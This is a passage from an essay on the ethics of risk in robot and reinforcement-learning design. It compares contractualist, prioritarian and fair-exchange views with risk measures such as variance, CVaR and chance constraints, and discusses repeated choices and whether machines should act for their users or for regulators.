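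The ex ante form has the opposite problem. Frick considers a third vaccine, which protects 999,000 children but does not work for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know. He rejects it because each of those 1,000 children faces certain death, but he accepts the vaccine that gives every child a 0.1% risk of death, even though both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Philosophers call victims *identified* if we know who they are, and *statistical* if we know only roughly how many there will be.

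Rüger asks what would happen if a computer failure erased the list of names. As far as anyone could tell, each child would again have a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick would have to accept the third vaccine. The same children would still die, and Rüger cannot see why losing the list should make the vaccine acceptable.

His second case has a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of regular glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the regular box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the regular box, any contractualist would say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the regular box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist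 must then let the person in the regular box die to spare 25 people a much smaller harm, the kind of trade contractualism was supposed to prevent.

Frick uses the case of Jones, a trapped miner, to defend giving priority to identified people. The money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the other miners would miss only a two-point reduction in risk. But he admits that the ex ante view may go "too far" if the money could instead protect 1,000 miners and save 20 lives on average. In that case, he would take total well-being into account. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also thinks the ex ante view fits many cases in which helping the people most at risk conflicts with saving the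 most lives, but that it may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

Steuwer tries to repair the ex ante form by making complaints depend on objective chances instead of on what we know. The Californian with the genetic predisposition is doomed from the moment the government chooses the dust, and so has a full complaint even if nobody knows who they are. Someone killed by a truly random process is luckless but not doomed, because they had a real chance of escaping. On this view, the government may use the roulette wheel but may not release the dust.

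This distinction matters for the high-variance policy because "10% of episodes are severe" can describe different situations. A sensor might fail at random moments, so that every pedestrian runs the same risk. Or the robot might never recognise wheelchairs, which one pedestrian in ten uses. Every wheelchair user then has a complaint of 100 and everyone else has none, so Steuwer would join the ex post contractualists in choosing the low-variance policy. Frick would too, if the company can find out who these pedestrians are. The distribution of episode costs is the same in both situations, so a designer can't tell them apart from the mean and CVaR 0.1 alone and has to check who is harmed.

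### Extra weight for the worse off

People who find contractualism too strict can still object to severe individual harm. *Prioritarians* add up benefits and harms across people, but they give more weight to those who are worse off. One simple way to do this is to add the square roots of people's well-being, because the square root rises more slowly as well-being increases. If wᵢ is the well-being of person i, the ex post and ex ante versions are

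$$V_{\text{post}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}\Big], \qquad V_{\text{ante}} = \sum_i \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w_i]}$$

An ex post prioritarian applies the weighting to how people's lives turn out and then takes the average over possible outcomes. An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's average first and applies the weighting to that. Suppose that every pedestrian starts with a well-being of 100 and faces the same risk, and leave return aside. The scores per person are:

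| Policy | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 9.48 | 9.49 |
| High-variance, severe in 10% of episodes | 9.00 | 9.49 |
| High-variance, severe in 8% | 9.20 | 9.59 |

The ex post prioritarian favours the low-variance policy even when it does somewhat more harm in total. But if fewer than about 5% of episodes are severe, the high-variance policy scores higher. The ex ante prioritarian is indifferent when expected harm is equal, because everyone's expected well-being is 90 under both policies. On this view, the high-variance policy scores worse only if the risk falls unequally. If the robot always hits the same 100 wheelchair users, for example, the policy's ex ante score also drops to 9.00.

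The ex post calculation resembles the squared penalty on large harms, but the reason for it is different. A prioritarian can agree that each unit of harm is the same size and still think it matters more when it falls on someone who is badly off. If well-being is valued by its square root, a harm of 14 counts nearly three times as much for a person whose well-being is 20 as for a person whose well-being is 100. To apply this, a designer would have to know how well off the affected people are, which a count of unsafe time steps does not show.

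The usual objection to the ex post version is that it can overrule people's own interests. Suppose only one pedestrian is affected and the chance of a severe episode is 7%. The high-variance policy gives that person an expected well-being of 93, against 90 for the low-variance one, yet the ex post prioritarian prefers the low-variance policy by 9.48 to 9.30. Concern for the worse off is an odd justification for this when nobody else is involved. The ex ante version avoids the problem, but if it relies on what the designer knows, it fails to account for hidden victims just as Frick's view does.

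Prioritarians can also consider whether people chose the risks they run. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, argue that a version of prioritarianism that accounts for responsibility can meet many of the plausible ethical requirements of managing risks in society. A pedestrian who happens to be on a delivery route has not weakened their claim to protection by choosing the risk.

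### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from each person's right not to have others expose them to risk. The right is *prima facie*, meaning that it can be overridden, though in his view a large benefit to other people is not enough to do so. It is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to drive in return.

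Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that "risk" in technical work can simply mean the statistical expectation of unwanted events. In that sense the two policies carry the same risk. His ethical criterion also depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. If the company sends every robot through a district whose residents rarely order anything, the exchange is unfair, and making the harm more even from one episode to the next does not make it fair.

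Taken strictly, the criterion counts against both policies. A pedestrian who never uses the service faces an expected 10 units of harm under either policy and gets no benefit in return, and the low-variance policy is certain to cause them at least 6. To meet the criterion, the company would have to give such people a share of the benefits or keep its robots away from them.

For residents who do use the service, the result of Hansson's criterion depends on what "advantage" means. Suppose each resident passes a robot once and the deliveries are worth 30 units to them. Before anyone passes a robot, each resident's expected gain is 20 units under both policies. Afterwards, everyone is at least 16 units ahead under the low-variance policy, while one person in ten is 70 units worse off under the high-variance one. The criterion therefore supports the low-variance policy only if it requires the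 system to leave each person better off in the end, not just offer them good prospects.

### Consent and compensation

Pedestrians, unlike customers, have not agreed to a company's terms, so defenders of the ex ante form rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would accept if asked. Steuwer points out that such consent is worth little if people would give it only because they lack information. A child with the fatal gene would refuse the vaccine if they knew about the gene. In the case of the lost finger, where chance alone decides who dies, knowing everything about themselves would not change anyone's mind.

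A bystander who gains nothing has no reason to accept either policy, even hypothetically. If forced to choose, a risk-neutral bystander would be indifferent because the expected harm is equal, while a cautious one would choose the low-variance policy. The same question arises for pedestrians near automated cars.

The company could try to make up for this with money. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airline could promise that sum to anyone it injures, or pay each of the ten million people at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Since the risk is one in a million, the two offers have the same expected value. An ex ante contractualist who assumes that people are risk-neutral has no reason to prefer the promise, and would have to prefer $1 in advance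 to the promise. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that his dollar settled the matter.

One answer is that people are risk-averse and would insist on the promise. Endörfer replies that a large enough payment, say $10,000 each, would change their minds. No sensible airline would offer that, because it would cost $100 billion, while paying ten victims $500,000 each would cost $5 million. Endörfer responds that contractualists cannot add up small costs across many payers, so the difference need not decide the question. He may be right in principle, but in practice a cautious ex ante contractualist will nearly always recommend insurance. Another answer is that we owe Jeb help simply because he needs it. But if this duty requires enough help to replace what he lost, it also removes the ex post objection to flying, and with it a main reason for preferring the ex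 ante form.

If the company fully compensated pedestrians for harm, even an ex post contractualist could choose the high-variance policy. Suppose that a unit of return can make up for a unit of harm. Over 1,000 deliveries, the company would have to pay pedestrians about 10,000 units under either policy, and no pedestrian would be worse off. It would keep 90,000 units under the high-variance policy and 80,000 under the low-variance one. Compensation might also be easier to manage under the high-variance policy, because the company would face about 100 serious claims instead of 1,000 small ones, many of which nobody would bother to make.

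Paying for harm does not always justify risking it. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they pay for the damage. He thinks this would be wrong even if the payment fully repaired the harm, because people can object to how the rule treats them as well as to the injury. A careful delivery company does nothing like this, but one that knows its robots cannot recognise wheelchairs, and decides that paying the victims is cheaper than fixing the fault, comes closer.

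Compensation also fails if the severe harm is death, because the company can pay the family but not the person who died. The ex post complaint is therefore not weakened. If the victim was a bystander, Frick's answer does not apply either, since the risk was never in that person's interest.

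## Whether variance is the right thing to reduce

A designer who accepts any of these arguments for the low-variance policy still has to decide what the learner should reduce. Variance is one option. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists it as one of the three most common risk measures in the field, along with CVaR and *value at risk*, which is the lowest cost that at most a share α of episodes exceed. A designer could also limit the chance of going over budget, minimise the worst possible cost, or require every episode to stay within budget. With α at 0.1 and a budget of 25, the two policies compare as follows:

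| Measure | High-variance policy | Low-variance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 900 | 16 |
| Chance of exceeding 25 | 10% | 0% |
| Value at risk 0.1 | 0 | 14 |
| CVaR 0.1 | 100 | 14 |
| Worst case | 100 | 14 |
| Every episode within 25? | No | Yes |

Value at risk is the only measure that favours the high-variance policy, because exactly 10% of that policy's episodes have a cost above 0. If 10.1% did, its value at risk would jump from 0 to 100. The other measures below the mean agree with each other, so distinguishing them requires other examples.

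### How variance misleads

Low variance means only that costs are predictable. A policy with a cost of 30 in every episode has zero variance but exceeds a budget of 25 every time.

Designers therefore usually add the variance to the mean, but the sum can rank policies absurdly. Suppose one policy causes either 0 or 10 units of harm with equal chance, and another always causes 10. The first never causes more harm than the second, and half the time it causes less. Yet the first has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 30, while the second scores 10, and lower is better. A policy that always causes 30 units of harm also scores 30, so this measure rates it exactly as good as the first.

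Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller incurs a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second incurs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second is worse in one case and no better in any other, but it has the lower mean plus variance, 3.44 compared with 3.75. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

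The ranking can even depend on the units. If the designer counts costs in tens, the policy that costs 0 or 10 scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the one that always costs 10 scores 1, so the preference reverses. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance removes the dependence on units, but it can still rank a policy worse than one that never costs less. A policy that costs 10 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores 12, while a policy that always costs 10 scores 10. This happens because both measures penalise unusually low-cost episodes as well as unusually high-cost ones. The standard semi-deviation counts only deviations above the mean, and adding it to the mean gives the first policy a score of 9.95.

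Variance also does not distinguish how often harm occurs from how severe it is. Suppose a *rare-disaster policy* causes harm of about 9 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and about 958 in the remaining one. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 900, the same as for the high-variance policy. Yet the high-variance policy's severe episodes are a hundred times as common and about a tenth as harmful.

### When variance is enough

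Economists have had the same argument about investments. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses an objection that the insurance theorist Karl Borch published in 1969. It concerns an investor who thinks any gamble with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 is as good as any gamble with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. One lottery ticket has equal chances of paying 25 or losing 5, and another has equal chances of paying 45 or losing 5. The tickets have those means and variances, but the second is plainly better. Borch told his students not to apply mean-variance analysis in practice.

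Johnstone and Lindley think he went too far, because the method works in two special cases. The first is when utility is quadratic. Unless the possible gambles are restricted, only quadratic utility has an average that depends on the mean and variance alone. This is an awkward assumption for money, because a quadratic utility function that reflects risk aversion eventually slopes downwards, so more money becomes worse.

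Harm is easier to fit with a squared penalty, because episode costs start at zero and their squares rise with them. The mean squared cost is 50 for a policy that is equally likely to cost 0 or 10, and 100 for one that always costs 10, so a designer who uses this penalty is right to rank the first policy higher. But that designer is minimising expected harm rather than variance for its own sake.

In the second case, costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is fully determined by its mean and standard deviation. CVaR 0.1 is then the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, so if two policies have the same mean, the one with the lower variance also has the lower CVaR. Costs may be roughly normal if they are the sum of many small, independent mishaps, but not if harm comes from rare accidents. For the high-variance policy, the formula gives a CVaR of 63, while the actual value is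 100.

Johnstone and Lindley point out that a random mixture of normal distributions is usually not normal. A robot's costs might follow one normal distribution on dry days and a different one on icy days, but its costs over the whole year would not be normal. An occasional fault has the same effect, so the normal case excludes many situations in which people worry about the tail.

### Limiting how often harm occurs

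Another option is to limit the chance that an episode goes over budget, which engineers call a chance constraint. Under such a limit, an excess of 1 counts the same as an excess of 10,000. Once an episode has passed the budget of 25, it already counts as a failure, so the controller has no safety reason to avoid further harm. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that can take a range of values. Even with collisions, a robot's designer would want to distinguish one that causes a bump from one that breaks a leg.

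A chance constraint is also similar to an ordinary limit on the mean. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A designer who limits the chance of failure is therefore risk-neutral about the number of bad episodes and ignores their severity.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this connection to enforce a chance constraint with a standard limit on total cost. Each unsafe time step effectively adds 1 to the total cost, and the expected number of unsafe steps per episode must not exceed δ. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, this limit ensures that at most a share δ of episodes contain an unsafe step. But the method can also reject policies that meet the chance constraint. Suppose the high-variance policy's costs are counts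 of unsafe steps and δ is 0.1. The policy meets the chance constraint because only 10% of its episodes contain an unsafe step, but it averages 10 unsafe steps per episode, a hundred times the limit.

A constraint can account for the size of the excess by limiting its average. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) use such a limit as their version of a CVaR constraint in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. The high-variance policy goes over the budget by 75 in 10% of episodes, for an average excess of 7.5, while the low-variance policy never goes over. But an excess of 7,500 in one episode out of 1,000 would also average 7.5, so this measure is risk-neutral about everything above the budget.

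Limiting value at risk is equivalent to imposing a chance constraint. Keeping value at risk at level 0.1 at or below 25 means letting at most 10% of episodes exceed 25. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which minimising value at risk leads to a very bad choice between two cost distributions. The first has a 40% chance of costing 1, a 40% chance of costing 2 and a 20% chance of costing 3. The second has the same probabilities, but the costs are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. Value at risk at level 0.3 is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it chooses the second despite the 20% chance of a ten billion cost.

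Value at risk can also hide a danger that appears when robots work together. Suppose two independent robots each have a 6% chance of costing 100. At the 0.1 level, the value at risk is 0 for either robot alone, but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 11.6%. A company could therefore pass a strict limit by submitting its robots for approval one at a time. CVaR at the same level is 60 for each robot and about 104 for the pair, which is less than the 120 obtained by adding the two robots' separate values.

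Value at risk has the advantage that engineers can check it without knowing the shape of the cost distribution. Akella and colleagues explain that the highest cost in N independent test runs is at least as high as the value at risk, with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. After 50 successful runs with a four-legged robot, they could be about 99.5% confident that it would avoid collisions at least 90% of the time. To bound CVaR this way, they would also need to know the highest possible cost, because a rare accident that the tests missed could be any size.

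They also report a simulated driving test in which the controller with the better average had the worse tail. Two neural-network controllers each steered a car through a left turn 1,000 times. One had learned by imitation, and the other relied on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep a system within safe limits. The barrier-function controller kept a better average margin from the edge of the permitted area, but it stayed inside that area in only 86.3% of runs, against 97.5% for the imitation-trained controller. It also had the worse value at risk and CVaR.

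A designer who looked only at the average would have chosen the controller that left its lane more often. But when Akella and colleagues examined parts of the run separately, they found that the imitation-trained controller was less risky while the car was settling into its lane, and the other was less risky afterwards. What a designer measures, and when, can therefore change the ranking as much as the choice of risk measure does.

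### Limiting every episode

A designer can avoid deciding how to weigh the tail by requiring every episode to keep its total cost at or below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes this as a constraint that must hold with probability 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a limit on damage in every episode with a limit on average damage. In its example, each move left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and the controller can keep going left until it goes right. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so damage and reward are always 5. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's policy goes left with a probability of five-sixths each time. Its average reward and damage are also 5, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5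 units of damage and about 2% exceed 20. The stricter limit doesn't lower the average reward here, because the controller can count the damage and stop.

In other tasks, keeping every trip within a cost limit reduces reward. Jiang and colleagues describe three routes with a cost limit of 4. One has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the other two each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. If every trip must stay within the limit, the controller can only take the first route, which they consider too conservative. If only the mean cost must stay within the limit, it can take one of the other routes half the time, for an average reward of 5.5, but half of its trips then exceed the limit. Whether the stricter rule is too conservative depends on what happens on those trips. If the cost is battery charge and the battery holds 4 units, the robot would be stranded on half of its trips under the mean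 limit.

The bigger problem is that outside a simulation, often no policy meets a limit with probability 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of a severe accident violates that requirement just as a one-in-ten chance does. Minimising the worst case has the same weakness because, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) points out, this measure ignores everything else about the distribution. A policy that causes 100 units of harm once in a billion episodes has the same worst case as one that causes 100 units every time, though only the second is obviously unacceptable.

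### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone approach the problem from the other direction, by asking what any sensible measure of a robot's risk should be like. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit money to cover the costs their robots may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and it should satisfy six axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Measures that fail it |
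|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another, whatever happens, needs at least as large a deposit | Mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of 5 adds 5 to the deposit | None of those discussed here |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Mean plus variance, exponential measure |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits | Mean plus variance, exponential measure, value at risk |
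| Comonotone additivity | Two robots whose costs rise and fall together need exactly that sum | Mean plus variance, exponential measure, semi-deviation |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probability of each cost need the same deposit | None of those discussed here |

Majumdar and Pavone say that mean plus variance also fails the second axiom, but this seems to be a mistake. Adding a guaranteed cost of 5 raises the mean by 5 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the total rises by 5, as the axiom requires.

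Only weighted averages of CVaRs, a family that includes the mean and the worst case, meet all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone call them *distortion risk metrics*. They note that the Basel Committee moved banking regulation towards this family in 2014, when it replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

The axioms give good reasons to reject mean plus variance and value at risk, but they don't show that a designer should be risk-averse. Someone who judges policies by expected harm can accept all six axioms, because the mean satisfies them. The axioms also apply only to a single assessment of risk, so they don't prevent a controller from abandoning its original plan partway through an episode.

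### Money, injuries and deaths

Before their six axioms, Majumdar and Pavone assume, as axiom zero, that costs are amounts of money. The deposit then has a clear meaning when a robot's costs are repairs, fuel and delays, because an owner who has set aside enough money can pay for them. But if the robot may injure people, the agency has to put a price on each injury, which brings back the difficulty of choosing a fixed penalty for harm, and no deposit can compensate a person the robot kills.

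Some of the axioms are less convincing without this assumption. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by comparing it to a change of units, such as counting in cents instead of dollars. But doubling the severity of every injury changes the harm itself, and could make matters more than twice as bad. A designer who thinks so can still use the axioms, but must first convert each injury into a measure of how bad it is.

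Subadditivity raises a different problem. Suppose an owner runs two independent robots, both with the high-variance policy. CVaR 0.1 is 100 for each robot but only 110 for the pair, because they rarely have severe episodes at the same time. A deposit of 110 instead of 200 makes sense for the owner, because money not needed for one robot can pay for the other's accident. But a pedestrian injured by the first robot doesn't benefit when the second has no accident. The lower figure describes the total harm, and each pedestrian's risk is still 10%.

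Anyone who thinks a single disaster is worse than the same injuries spread over separate accidents would also reject comonotone additivity, because it rules out any extra penalty for robots that fail together.

Majumdar and Pavone also question these two axioms. They describe a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. Its cost is the sum of a penalty for each task, but the robot cannot do one without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare the combined risk with two separate risks. They suggest that designers may need to drop or replace both axioms for such low-level control.

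They think law invariance should apply to any robot. But under law invariance, a robot that always injures wheelchair users can't require a larger deposit than one that injures the same share of pedestrians at random.

### Choosing the size of the tail

CVaR meets all six axioms at every value of α, so the axioms cannot help a designer choose one. The choice can decide which policy looks safer. The rare-disaster policy and the high-variance policy have the same mean and variance, but their CVaRs differ:

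| α | High-variance policy | Rare-disaster policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 958 |

With a budget of 25 on CVaR 0.1, the designer would accept the policy whose cost is occasionally 958 and reject the one whose cost never exceeds 100. More testing cannot show which α is right, because the table already assumes that the probabilities are known. The designer has to make a value judgement about how much a rare disaster matters compared with more frequent but smaller accidents. Only a designer who uses CVaR to guard against model error can base α on test data.

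In practice, the risk level is often set by convention. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes it as user-defined, typically a small value such as 0.1. Akella and colleagues report much stricter standards for products such as cars, factory robots and flight software, where the permitted chance of failure is between one in 10,000 and one in a billion, or lower.

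At those rates, CVaR 0.1 gives little information about the tail. If a policy does harm in at most a share α of its episodes, its CVaR is its mean cost divided by α. A budget of 25 on CVaR 0.1 is then the same as a budget of 2.5 on the mean. A delivery robot that causes 100,000 units of harm once in 10,000 deliveries has a CVaR 0.1 of 100, and so does a robot that causes 1,000 units once in 100 deliveries. To distinguish them, the designer needs a much smaller α, which requires much more evidence. By the 3/n rule, it takes about three million clean runs to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

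Some researchers let the user choose α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, think no single α is likely to suit every application. They associate small values with uses such as medical or legal advice, where a rare harmful answer may be unacceptable, and larger ones with casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. Their method trains one language model that takes α as an input, so users can change α without retraining the model. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) also lets α vary, in this case over time, because a changing environment may affect how much risk an agent tolerates.

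Letting users choose makes sense when they bear the harm themselves. But a delivery company with the same control could set α to 1 on a busy day, and the pedestrians its robots pass would have no say. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people assess risk in the same kind of task. For a car, that could mean studying drivers, but we can't infer how much risk drivers may impose on pedestrians from how much risk they take.

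## Whether many repetitions cancel the risk

A delivery company installs one policy in all its robots and runs it thousands of times. Suppose that a unit of harm cancels a unit of return and that the outcome of one delivery doesn't change the probabilities in another. Over 100 deliveries, the high-variance policy nets 9,000 units on average and the low-variance policy nets 8,000, and the chance that the high-variance policy nets less than the other is about 0.1%. Caution that seemed reasonable for a single delivery now seems harder to justify, because it gives up 1,000 units on average and almost never leads to a better total.

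### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets. The 100 bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money only if he wins 33 or fewer. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at one in 2,300.

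Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. Suppose the colleague has played 99 bets and would refuse another however much he has won or lost. He then prefers 99 bets to 100. Since he knows he will refuse the 100th bet, he treats the 99th as his last and refuses it too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. Samuelson proved that a person who maximises expected utility must refuse the whole sequence if they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. For the colleague, those levels run from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it.

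In a footnote, Samuelson warned against applying the result too broadly. Someone who would accept single bets once they were richer may have good reason to accept a long sequence now, provided that losses don't hurt too much at lower levels of wealth.

The exponential risk measure meets the theorem's condition exactly, because its ranking of two options never depends on the harm so far. With θ = 0.02, the high-variance policy scores 75.3 for one episode and 75,300 for 1,000 independent episodes, while the low-variance policy scores 79.8 and 79,800. A designer who uses this measure therefore never switches to the high-variance policy, even when that policy is practically certain to have the better total.

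CVaR 0.1 favors a different policy when the designer applies it to the total result of many episodes. The high-variance policy scores lower for one episode (0 against 76), but higher for 30 episodes (about 2,390 against 2,360) and for 1,000 (about 88,300 against 79,800). Similarly, Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that Buchak's theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility when people judge long courses of action as a whole. If they may judge each choice separately, Thoma thinks the theory can no longer be said to describe a steady attitude to risk.

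However, Buchak's theory makes sense of the colleague's choices. With the risk function p² and utility proportional to money, one bet is worth −$25, two are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9. He should therefore refuse one or two bets but accept three, even though he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth.

This breaks the principle that if you would rather not add a bet whatever the earlier bets have paid, you should prefer the package without it. Stefánsson identifies this principle as essential to the case against the colleague, but thinks that people who consider risk aversion rational have good reason to reject it. The third bet is unattractive alone, but adding it to the other two cuts the chance of losing money from 25% to 12.5%. However, the colleague would stop after two bets if he could, so he has to commit to all three in advance. A designer can make this kind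 of commitment more easily by fixing the policy in software.

The colleague said he was virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson shows that this reasoning can't serve as a general rule for choosing. Always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off would mean accepting a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The resulting preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose X offers a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, while Z offers a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. Under the rule, X is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than Z. But Z gives a better result than X about 74% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X.

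More bets don't make the total safer either. The standard deviation of the high-variance policy's cost is 30 for one episode and 3,000 for the total of 10,000 independent ones; only the average per episode becomes steadier. Samuelson points out that an insurer reduces each owner's risk by dividing the same ships among more owners, and that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. A company can divide its repair bills among shareholders in this way but can't divide a pedestrian's injury, so the objections on behalf of victims remain however many deliveries it makes.

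Repetition also steadies only the average of the quantity the designer adds up. If large harms are disproportionately bad, the designer should add up how bad each episode is rather than its raw harm. Under the squared penalty with k = 0.02, the low-variance policy will then almost certainly do better over thousands of independent episodes.

### The rescue centre and the lane change

Thoma applies the argument from repetition to machines. In one of her cases, an automated rescue centre has a single team and must choose between two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts the same, the second choice has the better expected result, because it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects many people to choose the first anyway, and doesn't think this irrational or immoral.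 For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, which brings the average down to 1.02.

Now suppose that a designer has to settle 100 independent choices of this kind with a single rule. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the 50% gamble saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%. The chance is actually about 0.04%, because the total falls below 100 only if the gamble succeeds 33 times or fewer, the same threshold as for the colleague's bets. Choosing the certain rescue every time now seems unreasonably cautious.

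The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. With a 34% chance of success, 100 gambles would save 102 people on average but would do worse than the certain rescues about 46% of the time. It would take about 33,500 independent rescues to bring that chance below 0.5%. Caution seems most reasonable in Thoma's altered case, which is also the case that needs the most repetitions before caution looks foolish.

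In her other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

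Over 100,000 independent choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma puts the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people at under 0.1%, though it is closer to 0.14%, and the chance that changing kills more than 250 at about 0.7%. The chance that changing lanes would kill more people overall than staying is roughly one in 10,000.

This case is weaker evidence that pure risk aversion is reasonable in a single choice. CVaR 0.1 is 0.03 deaths for staying in lane and 0.02 for changing, so it favours changing. It would favour staying only if it covered less than the worst 0.2% of outcomes. With Buchak's formula and a risk function of the form pᵏ, k would have to exceed 480 to favour staying. People who would stay in lane may be reluctant to endanger someone new by steering towards them, although Thoma asks readers to treat all such factors as equal.

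### Acting for the user or the regulator

A human driver might face a choice like this once in a lifetime, but a designer makes it for every car that runs the same software. Thoma therefore asks whom the machine acts for, which she calls the *moral proxy problem*. If it acts for its user, it should follow the judgement of someone facing a single choice, and may need to be risk-averse. If it acts for its designer or a regulator, it should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly gives a better total outcome across all the choices.

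Thoma gives several reasons for siding with the user. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for a decision that makes sense only as one of thousands. Users are also close to the harm and may have to live with the memory of it. And since reasonable people disagree about risk, a state or company that wants to stay neutral could let users set their own machines. But siding with the user leads to more harm in total, about 100 more deaths per 100,000 choices in the lane example.

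The argument from neutrality, like the argument for letting users choose α, is most convincing when users bear the harm themselves. In a talk on the same subject, Thoma acknowledges that a rule made to protect other people isn't usually paternalistic, but she thinks there may still be something paternalistic about imposing one attitude to risk where several are reasonable.

On the other hand, designers decide thousands of cases at once, and Thoma thinks it would be hard for them to ignore the total. Luck also largely determines which users' cars end up in dangerous situations, so it may be fairer to hold the company responsible than the unlucky users. But machines that act for the designer or regulator will sometimes do what people would reject even after careful thought. For example, a rescue centre might save nobody when it could certainly have saved one person. Companies and governments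 would also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves.

Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't solve the problem, because they can't negotiate a rule until they agree whether they are judging one lane change or 100,000. The outcomes are also independent, so making other people's cars risk-neutral doesn't improve a risk-averse user's own prospects, unlike a traffic rule that benefits every driver as long as the others follow it.

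Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, similarly distinguish AI agents that are proxies for their users from those that are tools. They think the choice between the two depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly puts a cautious client's savings into a very risky bet and wins. The adviser did not harm the client if the client was cautious only as a way of getting money, but did harm them if they also care about not taking such risks.

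Machines that copied their users' attitudes to risk would usually be risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral. But a user's attitude can be hard to identify. People's choices between hypothetical gambles change with the stakes and the method of asking, so Clatterbuck and colleagues consider general questions about risk-taking more reliable, though less precise. Users can also be cautious in conflicting ways. Someone who refuses every risky investment may end up with too little to retire on, so an agent that copies their caution in each decision can expose them to an overall risk they also want to avoid.

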